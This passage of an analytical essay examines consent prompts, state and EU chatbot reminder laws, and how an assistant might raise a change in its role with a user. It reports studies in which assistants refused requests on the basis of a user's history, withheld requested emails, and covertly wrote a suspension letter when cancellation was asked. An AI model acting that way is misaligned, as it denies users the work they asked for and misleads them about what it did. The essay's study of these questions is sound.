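Asking less often may not be enough. The fall in Anthropic's test gives the idea some support, but in Yan's study fewer requests were associated with more approvals. How often the right answer is no may matter more. Seven of Yan's 18 actions went beyond the user's instructions, and people who had to approve everything stopped 60% of them. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones and stopped it 13.6% of the time. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but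 people probably look harder when they expect to find something wrong. An assistant that asks only about doubtful actions would give them more reason to look.

Changing a request's appearance has the most direct experimental support, but Vance and colleagues tested it on security warnings, which people mostly want to obey once they notice them. People who notice a consent request may still not understand it or feel free to refuse. The cookie studies also show that companies can use striking design to get people to agree, so a provider that redesigns its requests should make both answers equally prominent.

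There is plausible but weaker evidence that people pay more attention to requests that are relevant to the moment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. People may overestimate how careful they are, but Yan's participants did distinguish between actions. Those who decided on each action individually allowed 88% of the calls to the airport and only 21% of the public posts.

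Another approach is to demand less of the user's attention. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together, and interrupts only for access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. An assistant could likewise hold Dana's emails for an hour so that she could check them together. This works only for actions the assistant can delay or undo, so it should still ask before doing anything else that matters to her.

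### Permission prompts and talks about the relationship

A conversation about how an assistant's role has changed might tire people differently than permission requests do. Permission requests can arrive dozens of times an hour, interrupt a task and need only a click. An assistant might raise its role as a confidant two or three times a year, so the user has little chance to get used to it.

A single conversation of this kind could still be worse for Dana than a hundred prompts if she felt rebuked and began to avoid whatever seemed to set it off. A company that checked only whether she read the message would miss this, because she would have read it closely.

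The two could also affect each other. If the conversation begins in the same kind of box as the email approvals, with the same two buttons, Dana may dismiss it before reading it, as Böhme and Köpsell's users seem to have done with anything that looked like a licence. None of these experiments tested a conversation about a relationship with an assistant, so any claim about its effects is an inference. To measure them, researchers would have to record whether people understood the question, felt free to answer it, and went on confiding in the assistant afterwards.

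## Whether reminders inside a chat protect users

Many recent laws require a chatbot to display a reminder every few hours that it isn't human. Unlike a consent request, the reminder doesn't require the user to make a decision. Supporters hope it will stop people from growing too attached. If it worked, it would be an easy way to slow an assistant's gradual change from editor to confidant.

### What New York and California require

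New York has the simplest rule. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires companies to give "AI companion" users of any age a clear notice that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required at most once a day.

New York's rules on AI companions may not apply to Dana's assistant. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A general-purpose assistant that waits for Dana to mention her feelings could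 fall outside it, however much she confides.

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. But the company must give adults a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Dana is not misled, so she would not get one. The law requires timed reminders only for users the company knows are minors. Every three hours, they must see a message that suggests a break and repeats that the chatbot is not human.

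California's governor signed a second law on 10 September 2026 that deletes the rule for minors and replaces it. From July 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must give children a notice in suitable language and repeat it "periodically during extended interactions". They must also limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The old duty seems to end on 1 January 2027, which would leave six months with no timed reminder for children. OpenAI supported the new law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The state no longer depends on reminders alone, because a time limit works even if a child ignores every message.

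### The other states and the European Union

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* compares how often eleven of the laws, all but Hawaii's, require reminders.

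| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California (until the change in 2027), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No timed reminder | Every three hours |

The content of the reminders varies too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, California and Oregon also require a suggestion to take a break, while Washington requires more frequent reminders for minors but no such suggestion. Washington also goes furthest in forbidding false claims, since companies there must stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses, so their laws are more likely than New York's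 to apply to an assistant like Dana's. More laws may follow, as the forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

A three-hour timer that covers only one sitting doesn't track drift that builds up over months. Suppose Dana confides in her assistant for 40 minutes a night on 150 nights. She would spend 100 hours doing so without ever reaching the three-hour mark. If New York's law covered her, she would see the same opening notice up to 150 times.

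The European Union requires less repetition. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one. Providers must give notice no later than the first interaction, but can omit it if the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. This rule guards against deception at the start and does not regulate the relationship afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) point out in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that the article does not prescribe a design.

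### The theory behind reminders

New York legislator Alex Bores explains the purpose of the state's reminder rule in *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), from the public broadcaster BTPM. He says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" of growing attached.

1. During long or frequent conversations, users forget that the chatbot is an AI.
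2. Forgetting this causes them to become attached.
3. Reminding them weakens the attachment or stops it from forming.

Most adults who talk to a chatbot already know it is an AI. After short conversations with a chatbot about policy, 98 to 99% of participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study knew they had talked to an AI, including those who had seen no label. This might not hold in long relationships, but the people Lee and colleagues interviewed kept files to restore a companion's personality after an update, which they would have had no reason to do if they believed the companion was human. The exceptions are young children, some people with dementia, people with delusions about a chatbot, and anyone a chatbot has misled about being an AI.

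The second step does no better, because people become attached even when they know they are talking to an AI. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* draws on earlier studies to explain how conversations come to matter to users who understand the technology. Kirk and colleagues' participants mostly saw the AI as a tool, but the warmer versions still left them sadder at parting. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who expected less judgement from an AI were more likely to choose one, so for some people a reminder that the AI is not human describes part of its appeal.

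Bores's own version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require users to forget that the chatbot is software. A smoker knows that smoking causes cancer but may think about it more when a warning is in view. Perhaps users also know that the chatbot is software but rarely think about it until a reminder brings it to mind. This version could still hold if the first step failed, but it depends on the third step, which has almost no direct evidence for or against it.

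A user can know that a chatbot is a program and still believe that it worries about her between conversations. A bill on the New York State Senate's website would have required a notice that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which at least addresses that belief. The enacted section requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

### The argument that reminders could do harm

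Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that mandatory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may fail or even backfire. Their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, reports no new experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper, and Campos-Castillo explains it further in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*.

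Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's first and best-supported claim is that reminders may do nothing, because several studies have found that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it is an AI.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could cause distress. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't a person. Someone who feels that only the chatbot is on her side might feel lonelier if a notice reminded her that it isn't a person. They expect the risk to depend on the subject of the chat, so a reminder during a chat about recipes would probably be harmless. New York's section makes no exception for a user who is upset.

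Reminders might even strengthen attachment by encouraging users to disclose more. People tell chatbots things partly because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip, and decades of research show that sharing intimate details makes people feel closer. This effect is plausible, but nobody has shown that a reminder makes users disclose more.

The most serious claim is Campos-Castillo's worry that stressing that a companion cannot be reached in this reality could lead a vulnerable person to consider suicide as a way to reach it. The evidence is a young person's final message, expressing a wish to join the chatbot, and similar notebook entries by two teenagers. These cases show that some people have had this idea, but not that a reminder prompted it. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether the teenagers' interest in other realities led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress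 caused both. The possibility is still a good reason to test reminders carefully on people at risk before requiring them for everyone.

If reminders do nothing because users already know the fact, they should not cause distress or encourage confiding either. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo can reply that a known fact may still hurt when someone brings it up, as a widow may be hurt by a letter addressed to her husband. That is fair, but Bores relies on the same idea, that calling a fact to mind can have effects that merely knowing it does not. Once they accept this, they cannot rule out that a reminder sometimes loosens an attachment. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger, and for which users.

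### The case for keeping them

Some arguments for reminders don't depend on attachment. People are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, and a company that hides this deceives them even if knowing wouldn't have changed their behavior. The minority who mistake an AI for a person could lose a lot, for instance by sending money to someone who doesn't exist. A notice costs almost nothing to display, and a regulator can easily check for it.

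These are good arguments for an honest notice at the beginning and for Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human, but weaker arguments for repeating the notice. A user who did not understand the first notice may need a second, but one who understood it gains little from the fiftieth and will probably be so used to the notices by then that she no longer reads them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts and want research on when to send or pause them.

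### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

The best experiment on notices inside a chat concerns political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 applied. Each person rated one of 60 policies, such as a flat tax, on scales from 0 to 100, then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot supposedly provided by a campaign, and rated the policy again. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model instructed to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

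The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. The first group saw no notice. Before the chat, the second group saw a card that carried the EU's label for AI-generated content and stated that their conversation partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with added text that began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The added text named the policy the chatbot would argue for, described its method, quoted part of its instructions and revealed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim. This group's banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot behaved the same way in every condition, because its server received no information about which notice each person had seen.

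| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The identity disclosure made practically no difference. A small study can fail to detect a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided beforehand that an effect of less than 3.7 points would be too small to matter. Their statistical model estimated the difference at 0.06 points, with a plausible range of about two points either way. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. The label also made no meaningful difference to how manipulated they felt or how warmly they felt towards the chatbot.

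Adding the intent disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half, and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw the disclosure argued back more in their heads, found the chatbot more manipulative and rated it 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They also thought worse of the campaign and favoured stronger penalties against it, though they were not noticeably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without the disclosure, so leaving early does not explain the drop in persuasion.

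The likely explanation is that the second notice told people something new. Almost everyone could tell that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label later wrongly remembered seeing one. Most could not have known that the AI had been instructed to change their minds. Research on advertising has found that people examine a message more critically once they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and that a disclosure adds little when the aim is already obvious. Participants' answers fit this account, but the researchers asked about counterarguing after asking about attitudes, so the answers cannot show that one caused the other.

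The notice revealed several things at once, so it's unclear which of them mattered. Learning that the chatbot was hiding its aim may have put people off more than the aim itself. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they did not want to look gullible after a warning. The researchers used a single model with one strong set of instructions, and chose policies on which people had been persuadable before. People had to keep the notice on screen for at least ten seconds, a delay few companies would choose. The notice might also become less effective with repetition. Its value depends on the company's honesty, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want any duty to disclose to be binding and open to audit.

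The chatbot had instructions to argue from evidence, so a notice that halves its influence could also make people discount accurate information, for example from a public health service.

### Why attachment may respond differently

An intent disclosure that helps people resist persuasion may not protect people like Dana, because attachment differs from persuasion in several ways. Most people don't want a stranger to change their politics secretly, so they resist once they notice. Someone who wants comfort may not want to resist it, and many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants carried on despite knowing the risks.

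A general-purpose assistant's aim is also harder to state. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had one written goal that participants could read in a few seconds, but a general-purpose assistant's manner comes from months of training towards several goals, including being helpful, being pleasant and perhaps keeping customers. An honest notice might read, "We trained this assistant to sound warm, and we may earn more if you use it more." Users could dismiss that. A notice would be more informative if the company had told the assistant to do something specific, such as recommend a paid service or discourage people from leaving.

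People's attitude to a tax can also change in ten minutes, whereas attachment grows over many conversations. The intent disclosure did make people rate the chatbot as colder, which is mildly encouraging, but they had only just met it. Such a notice may have less effect on someone who already regards the assistant as a friend, or may simply hurt them.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of reminders in a companion app. Campos-Castillo calls for such research and says there's no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. A useful trial would assign users to different notices for several months and measure their loneliness, time with other people and attachment to the chatbot. The state laws may provide rougher evidence from 2027, when teenagers in Washington should see a reminder every hour and those in Oregon every three hours.

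### Reminders to take a break

Break reminders suggest an action and don't depend on what users believe about the chatbot. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* describes them as "gentle reminders" of how long the user has been chatting, with a suggestion to pause. OpenAI said that it wanted people to leave once they had done what they came for and that it did not judge success by time spent. It does not seem to have published figures on whether the reminders shorten sessions or help anyone, though it could find out quite easily because it knows how long people stay after seeing one.

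Gambling companies have used similar messages for longer. A 2021 review of 18 studies by Bjørseth and colleagues found that pop-up messages had moderate effects on gambling behaviour, but many of the studies took place in laboratories. The effects were much smaller on a real gambling site, where Auer and Griffiths (2015) compared two messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine, using 800,000 sessions with each. A plain message led 0.67% of the gamblers who saw it to stop. A fuller one, which told them how few people play that long and invited them to reconsider some common beliefs about winning, led 1.39% to stop, a difference of only about seven people in every thousand.

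Prompts to limit screen time have a mixed record. TikTok set a default limit of an hour a day for teenagers, after which they have to enter a passcode to continue. In the company's tests, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. An app called one sec did much better. It makes people wait a few seconds when they open a distracting app, then offers them the chance to close it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks, who closed the distracting app on 36% of their attempts to open it. These users had chosen to install one sec, so they already wanted to cut down. In a separate experiment, the offer to back out had the strongest effect, while a message asking people to think about their use did not help.

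These results favour prompts that make stopping easy for people who already want to stop. They are less relevant to attachment to an assistant. Shorter sessions are a reasonable aim for slot machines, because players lose more money on average the longer they play. An hour's conversation with an assistant might be the best part of a lonely person's day, or it might be keeping her from sleep, and a timed reminder would appear in either case. It could also appear while someone is describing a crisis, when "time for a break?" might feel like a dismissal.

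### Which reminders the evidence supports

The evidence supports telling users what they don't already know, and most adults already know that a chatbot is an AI. If a chatbot has instructions to persuade or sell, users should learn this before the conversation starts and be able to see it throughout, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A company could reasonably also tell users other facts they may get wrong, such as that the assistant can't check on them tomorrow, though nobody has tested whether that would change how attached they become.

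A notice that the assistant is an AI belongs at the start of a chat, and again whenever a user asks or seems to be mistaken about it. No trial supports repeating the notice every three hours. Until someone tests repeated reminders on distressed users, it would be sensible to let companies delay a reminder while a user is in crisis, provided the assistant never claims to be human in the meantime. Break reminders are better shown at a pause in the conversation, with an easy way to stop, and users who want them should be able to choose the interval.

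The case for repeated reminders is strongest for children, because they are more likely to misunderstand what a chatbot is. Even for them, the benefit is plausible rather than demonstrated, and California's new law sensibly adds limits that work whether or not the child pays attention. The law also requires companies to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. That is a lower standard than testing whether the features protect anyone, but New York's reminder rule requires neither test. There is currently no good evidence that repeated reminders protect adults who have knowingly chosen to talk to a chatbot, and there is some reason to worry about how they affect the loneliest.

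## How an assistant could raise and settle a change of scope

A reminder on a three-hour timer appears whether someone is confiding in the assistant or fixing a spreadsheet. Shi and colleagues propose tying notices to the change in use instead. At sign-up, the company would tell users that their conversations may come to include emotional support, that this can make people less inclined to turn to each other, and that an AI is no substitute for human connection. The assistant would later notify users whenever it detected that a conversation had moved from help with a task to emotional support.

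### The case for a notice at the shift

Shi and colleagues' main reason is that most users may not notice the shift as it happens, and a brief notice would make it visible. They also think current law targets the wrong problem. California's first companion law, for example, deals with harm within a single conversation, while the effect that worries them builds up over weeks and on general-purpose assistants. The notice at sign-up also has the advantage of reaching people before any conversation has changed what they want. Dana could have considered it in January, before there was a confidant to lose.

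They expect notices to make people more aware that they can come to prefer AI, but not to stop it from happening. They would add measures such as independent audits, prompts to share a worry with a friend or a professional, and a limit on how much an assistant remembers from one emotional conversation to the next. They also want regulators to stop companies from judging emotional conversations by how long people stay.

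The proposed notice tells Dana that something has changed but gives her nothing to decide. Shi and colleagues don't say how sure the assistant should be before it speaks up, or how often it may repeat itself. The trigger also fits their argument badly, because they are worried about a pattern over months and the notice responds to a shift within one conversation. A worker who vents once about a colleague while writing an email would get it. By May, Dana opens the app at night with no task, so a rule that looks literally for a shift from task to feelings would miss the conversations that matter most.

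### Why an accurate detector would often be wrong

Suppose that 3% of 10,000 conversations are emotional, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 270 of the 300 emotional conversations but also flags 485 of the 9,700 ordinary ones, so only about 36% of its 755 flags are right. The detector is fairly accurate, but ordinary conversations are so much more common that its false flags outnumber its correct ones.

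The product sends fewer mistaken notices if it waits for a pattern. Suppose the 10,000 conversations come from 1,000 people who each have ten in a month. Fifty of them confide in the assistant and have six emotional conversations each, and the other 950 have none. If the product sends a notice after every flag, about 380 of those 950 people will get at least one by mistake, because the chance that none of a person's ten ordinary conversations is flagged is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the product waits until it has flagged four of a person's ten conversations, nearly every notice is right, because it still notifies about 49 of the 50 who confide and only about one of the other 950.

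The rule would also notify few casual users. If the 300 emotional conversations came from 300 people who had one each, it would notify about two of them. This is a good result because a single emotional conversation is usually only a change of topic.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that a detector's mistakes are random, when they tend to fall on the same people. A novelist writing about grief might trigger a false alarm every other day, and so might a nurse who asks how to talk to dying patients. If 20 of the 950 people were like this, and the detector wrongly flagged half of their conversations, about 17 of them would reach four flags. The share of correct notices would then fall from 98% to about 73%.

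Waiting to give notice also has drawbacks. In Shi and colleagues' study with OpenAI, a month of daily conversations was enough to shift people's preferences, so a notice given after a month may come after the change it was meant to warn about. The product would also have to count how often someone seems upset, which is sensitive information. It could store only that count and delete it after a month or two.

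### From noticing a change to letting an agreement expire

The changes that most need Dana's agreement are the easiest to notice. When she connects her inbox, the product immediately records that the assistant has a new power. It can also detect when software is about to use a note from a private conversation for something else, such as an email to a recruiter. Only changes in the assistant's role and in her reliance on it have to be guessed from what she types, and she doesn't need anyone's permission to make those.

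The assistant next chooses when to ask. It has to ask about a new power before first using it, but it can usually wait a few days to ask about memory. The end of a daytime task is a reasonable time, for the same reason that Dewing approaches people with dementia when they are at ease. The worst time is just after the assistant has comforted Dana, when she is most likely to say yes out of gratitude.

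The assistant should then describe what the software stores or does, without commenting on Dana's character. For example, it could say "Your memory now includes notes about your sleep," which she can check. If it said "You seem to be relying on me a lot," it might be wrong, and even if it were right, she might take it as a criticism.

Each option has to lead to a different result that the product can deliver. One option should be to leave things as they are, and choosing it should take no more effort than choosing any other. If the question is about giving the assistant a new power, leaving things as they are means the assistant doesn't get the new power.

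Specific suggestions seem to work better than an open invitation to edit. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely, another saw suggestions for removing or blurring particular details, such as replacing "18 years old" with "young adult", and a third could change nothing. The suggestions significantly reduced the identifying details that people left in, without making their answers less relevant or clear. People who edited freely sometimes added new personal details. Yet all three groups felt similarly in control, so asking Dana whether she feels in control of what the assistant remembers about her would reveal little. The participants were dealing with a single interview for researchers, and Dana may find it much harder to look through months of confidences. Seeing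 the actual notes with a suggestion beside each would probably still help her.

Once Dana answers, the assistant should repeat her decision in a sentence and let her correct it. Her settings should include a record of what she allowed, for what purpose and when, which she can read and change. This would give assistants a written account of the original terms, which research studies have and assistants lack. The product also has to enforce the record, because a note that the model only interprets may stop working after the next update.

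Acting on the answer matters most when the answer is no. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes an exhausted worker who tells an assistant several times that they won't write a report that night. The assistant responds to every refusal with sympathy and an easier way to write the report. The worker eventually gives in, feels rather proud, and trusts the assistant more. Yao attributes this to the assistant's own earlier guesses about the user, which stay in the conversation and come to outweigh the latest message. The scene illustrates a theory, and Yao does not measure how often such things happen. But a permission request could easily work the same way, with each refusal met by a gentler version of the question. After Dana refuses, the assistant should drop the subject for several months unless she brings it up.

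Finally, permissions should expire. Access to Dana's inbox might end after six months, or when she finds a job, and the assistant would then go back to drafting messages for her to send. Limits that protect her, however, should last until she lifts them. If these limits also expired, a user who stopped answering questions would gradually lose every protection she had asked for.

### Two ways of asking Dana

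One afternoon in May, Dana finishes a cover letter, and the assistant says it has a question about her settings that can wait if she is busy. She tells it to go ahead. "You turned memory on in January for job applications," it says. "It now also keeps what you tell me in the evenings about the layoff and not sleeping. You can leave it like that, keep only the job notes, or go through the evening notes and choose which to keep. You can still talk to me at night whichever you pick." Dana asks whether the evening notes could end up in a cover letter, and the assistant says that at the moment they could. She tells it to keep everything but leave the evening notes out of anything she sends to an employer. The assistant repeats that back, shows her where the setting is, and asks whether she wants another look at her last paragraph.

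The exchange is about the software's memory, and the assistant doesn't ask Dana to justify the evenings. She had assumed that the two kinds of conversation were separate, and she learns that they are not. She chooses an option the assistant had not listed, so the product needs a way to carry it out. If the product can only keep every note or delete every note, the assistant should tell her so before she chooses.

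Suppose the assistant instead raises the matter at one in the morning, after Dana has written that she can't stop crying. "I notice that our conversation has moved from task support to emotional support," it says. "Please remember that I am an AI and not a substitute for human connection. Would you like to continue with emotional support or return to a task?" Dana types "sorry" and closes the app.

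The second version goes wrong because it describes what Dana is doing when she is least able to hear that as neutral, even though every statement in it is true. Its wording is close to what Shi and colleagues' notices would convey. Its question also makes her ask for comfort a second time, and neither answer would change what the software stores or may do. Nobody seems to have tested wordings like these against each other, so the first version may also have faults. Some users would find even a polite question about their evenings intrusive, which is a reason to ask it only once and accept a noncommittal answer.

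### When the assistant holds users to their history

Keeping a record of what Dana agreed to creates a new risk that the assistant will hold her to it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports three studies of assistants that let a user's history outweigh their current request.

Yang collected 118 public reports from users. In one, a user who asked for one last image prompt had already announced several "final" attempts that day. The assistant listed them, called the requests procrastination, and refused to help. Another assistant refused a technical request because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly. Yang searched for complaints of this kind, so the reports show that such refusals happen but not how often.

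The second study tested six models. Each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. Depending on the conversation, the executive insisted that the removal had been right, wavered, or came to regret it. The executive then reversed course and asked for a matching document, either an offer to reinstate Alex or an announcement ruling out Alex's return. The models produced the document in 197 of 270 runs. Five of the models also got the same requests with no history and produced all 130 documents, so the resistance came from the conversation rather than the task itself.

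GPT-5.5 produced the document in all 45 of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in only 4, and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Of the 197 documents produced, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, most of which softened the message. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, 9 did what the founder asked, 45 withheld the email, and 36 announced a pause or delay instead of a decision to stay private. When Yang's simulated executive asked for an opinion, almost every model gave one based on the earlier conversation, including those that had complied. So the models differed more in whether they acted on a view uninvited than in whether they had formed one.

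In the third study, 360 US adults managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. An assistant helped them write to other investors in support of the startup. After the main backer withdrew $6,000, they chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's reply followed one of six scripts.

| How the assistant responded | Sent a letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
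|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing their history | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision without citing their history | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questioned it using their own earlier reasons | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 86.7% | 11.7% |

The last row is the most worrying. Three-quarters of that group sent a letter that kept the investment pending, yet on average they rated the assistant as questioning their decision no more than people whose assistant had obeyed did. Eleven of them later said that they still wanted to cancel. Assistants that argued openly also stopped some people from acting, but those people could see the argument.

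The second row matters more for anyone designing a consent question, since even a polite request for permission cut the share who went through with their decision by almost 28 percentage points. Part of the drop may have occurred because the assistant that asked permission had not yet written anything, so people had to take another step to get their letter. It is also unclear whether the people who stopped were worse off. Even in the group whose assistant simply complied, 26 of 60 later said they would rather suspend than cancel. Only seven people in that group sent nothing, so at least 19 of the 26 sent a cancellation and then said they would rather suspend. A pause might have helped them. Yang recommends asking when the stakes justify the delay, which seems right, though we can't tell from an invented investment how high the stakes should be.

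Yang tested long conversations, not memory that lasts across months, and the simulated executive gave no reason for the reversal. A user who explains what has changed might meet less resistance. Still, the fairly clear lesson is that what a user says now should replace an earlier recorded agreement. If Dana decides in May to use the assistant only for job applications and then starts talking about her mother in July, the assistant should not answer that this is outside the agreed scope.

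This is harder to accept when the rule was meant to bind her later self. In Yang's first study, a programmer who wanted to learn reported telling an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Yang treats this as a different case because the user had authorised the rule, while the other assistants acted on their own interpretation of the user.

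A workable compromise is for the assistant to obey at once when Dana narrows a permission, but to remind her of the rule before doing as she says when she asks for something that one of her own rules forbids. Suppose she has told it never to mention her health in emails, then asks it to explain to a recruiter that she has been ill. It could ask, "You wanted health kept out of these. Include it this time?" and include it if she says yes. If she wants more protection from her own impulses, she could decide in advance that lifting a rule takes a day.

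### When asking is wrong

Shi and colleagues cite the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family testified to the Senate that the chatbot had gradually presented itself as his truest confidant, one that knew him better than his brother did. Telling him that the conversation had become emotional would have been far from enough. Asking whether he accepted the chatbot's new role would have been worse, because no answer he gave could have made it acceptable for a chatbot to replace the people who could help him.

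Someone in acute distress should not have to answer questions about scope. A question about the assistant's role may sound as though the assistant is preparing to leave, and a frightened or exhausted person may be unable to think it through. The assistant should respond to what the person has said. If there is any hint of suicide, the assistant should ask about it plainly and give the number of a crisis line or the emergency services. It should help the person reach someone who can be with them that night, and keep talking while they do. It should never promise secrecy or suggest that it understands the person better than their family does.

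Earlier agreements should not keep the assistant from responding to danger. If Dana has limited it to job applications, that limit does not apply when she writes that she doesn't want to wake up. Waiting for four flagged conversations makes sense for a question about memory, but a sign of danger in one message is enough to act on, because a false alarm only leads to an awkward question and she could die if the assistant misses a real one. Any question about her settings can wait until she is better.

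An assistant should not raise a change of scope when the user has a deadline in ten minutes, because the user will probably agree without thinking it over. If a partner can read the screen, a message that mentions "your conversations about your marriage" could put the user in danger, so the first line should not name the subject, and the user should be able to choose when to open the rest. If the provider will make a change regardless of the answer, it should announce the change, because asking would falsely imply that the user had a say.

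### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish long documents describing how their models should behave, but neither company appears to tell its model to raise a change in its own role.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. This guidance would affect how Claude talks to Dana on any given night, but it doesn't call for a conversation about how their talks at night have changed.

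The constitution also includes a test, quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, of whether Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Asking for access to Dana's data just after comforting her, because she is then most likely to agree, would fail that test. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes another passage, which warns against judgemental, paternalistic or preachy replies. A model following both passages would have some reason to tell Dana about a change and some reason to leave her alone, and Anthropic mostly trusts it to judge which reason matters more.

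OpenAI gives more specific guidance on memory in the version of its Model Spec published on 29 October 2026. One of the document's five main values is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should use a person's history to adjust its replies, but not overgeneralise from it, override the details of a request or reveal private information. If models followed these rules, they would avoid most of the problems Yang found.

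Under the same guidance, models should work remembered information in silently or naturally where they can. This makes conversation smoother, and few people want to be told every time an assistant uses a detail it has remembered. But it also makes it harder for users to notice how much the assistant has stored. Dana assumed that her evenings were separate from her cover letters partly because nothing had ever shown her otherwise.

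On long-term interests, OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond if they had more information or time. It may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's agency. The rule closest to a duty to raise a change of scope, again in Mowshowitz's summary, is that the model should check when it expects that people might not endorse their own request on reflection. Drift tends not to trigger this rule because it involves no single request that Dana would disown.

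OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. That is the right commitment on reliance, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it. Neither company's document exactly describes the behaviour users get. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

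Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. Either company could add a good difficult case, such as a user who first used the assistant as an editor and slowly came to confide in it. But a model that has only the current conversation and a few notes can't reliably detect how the relationship has changed over several months. The company can detect this, so it has to address much of the problem through the product's design.

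### Four designs compared

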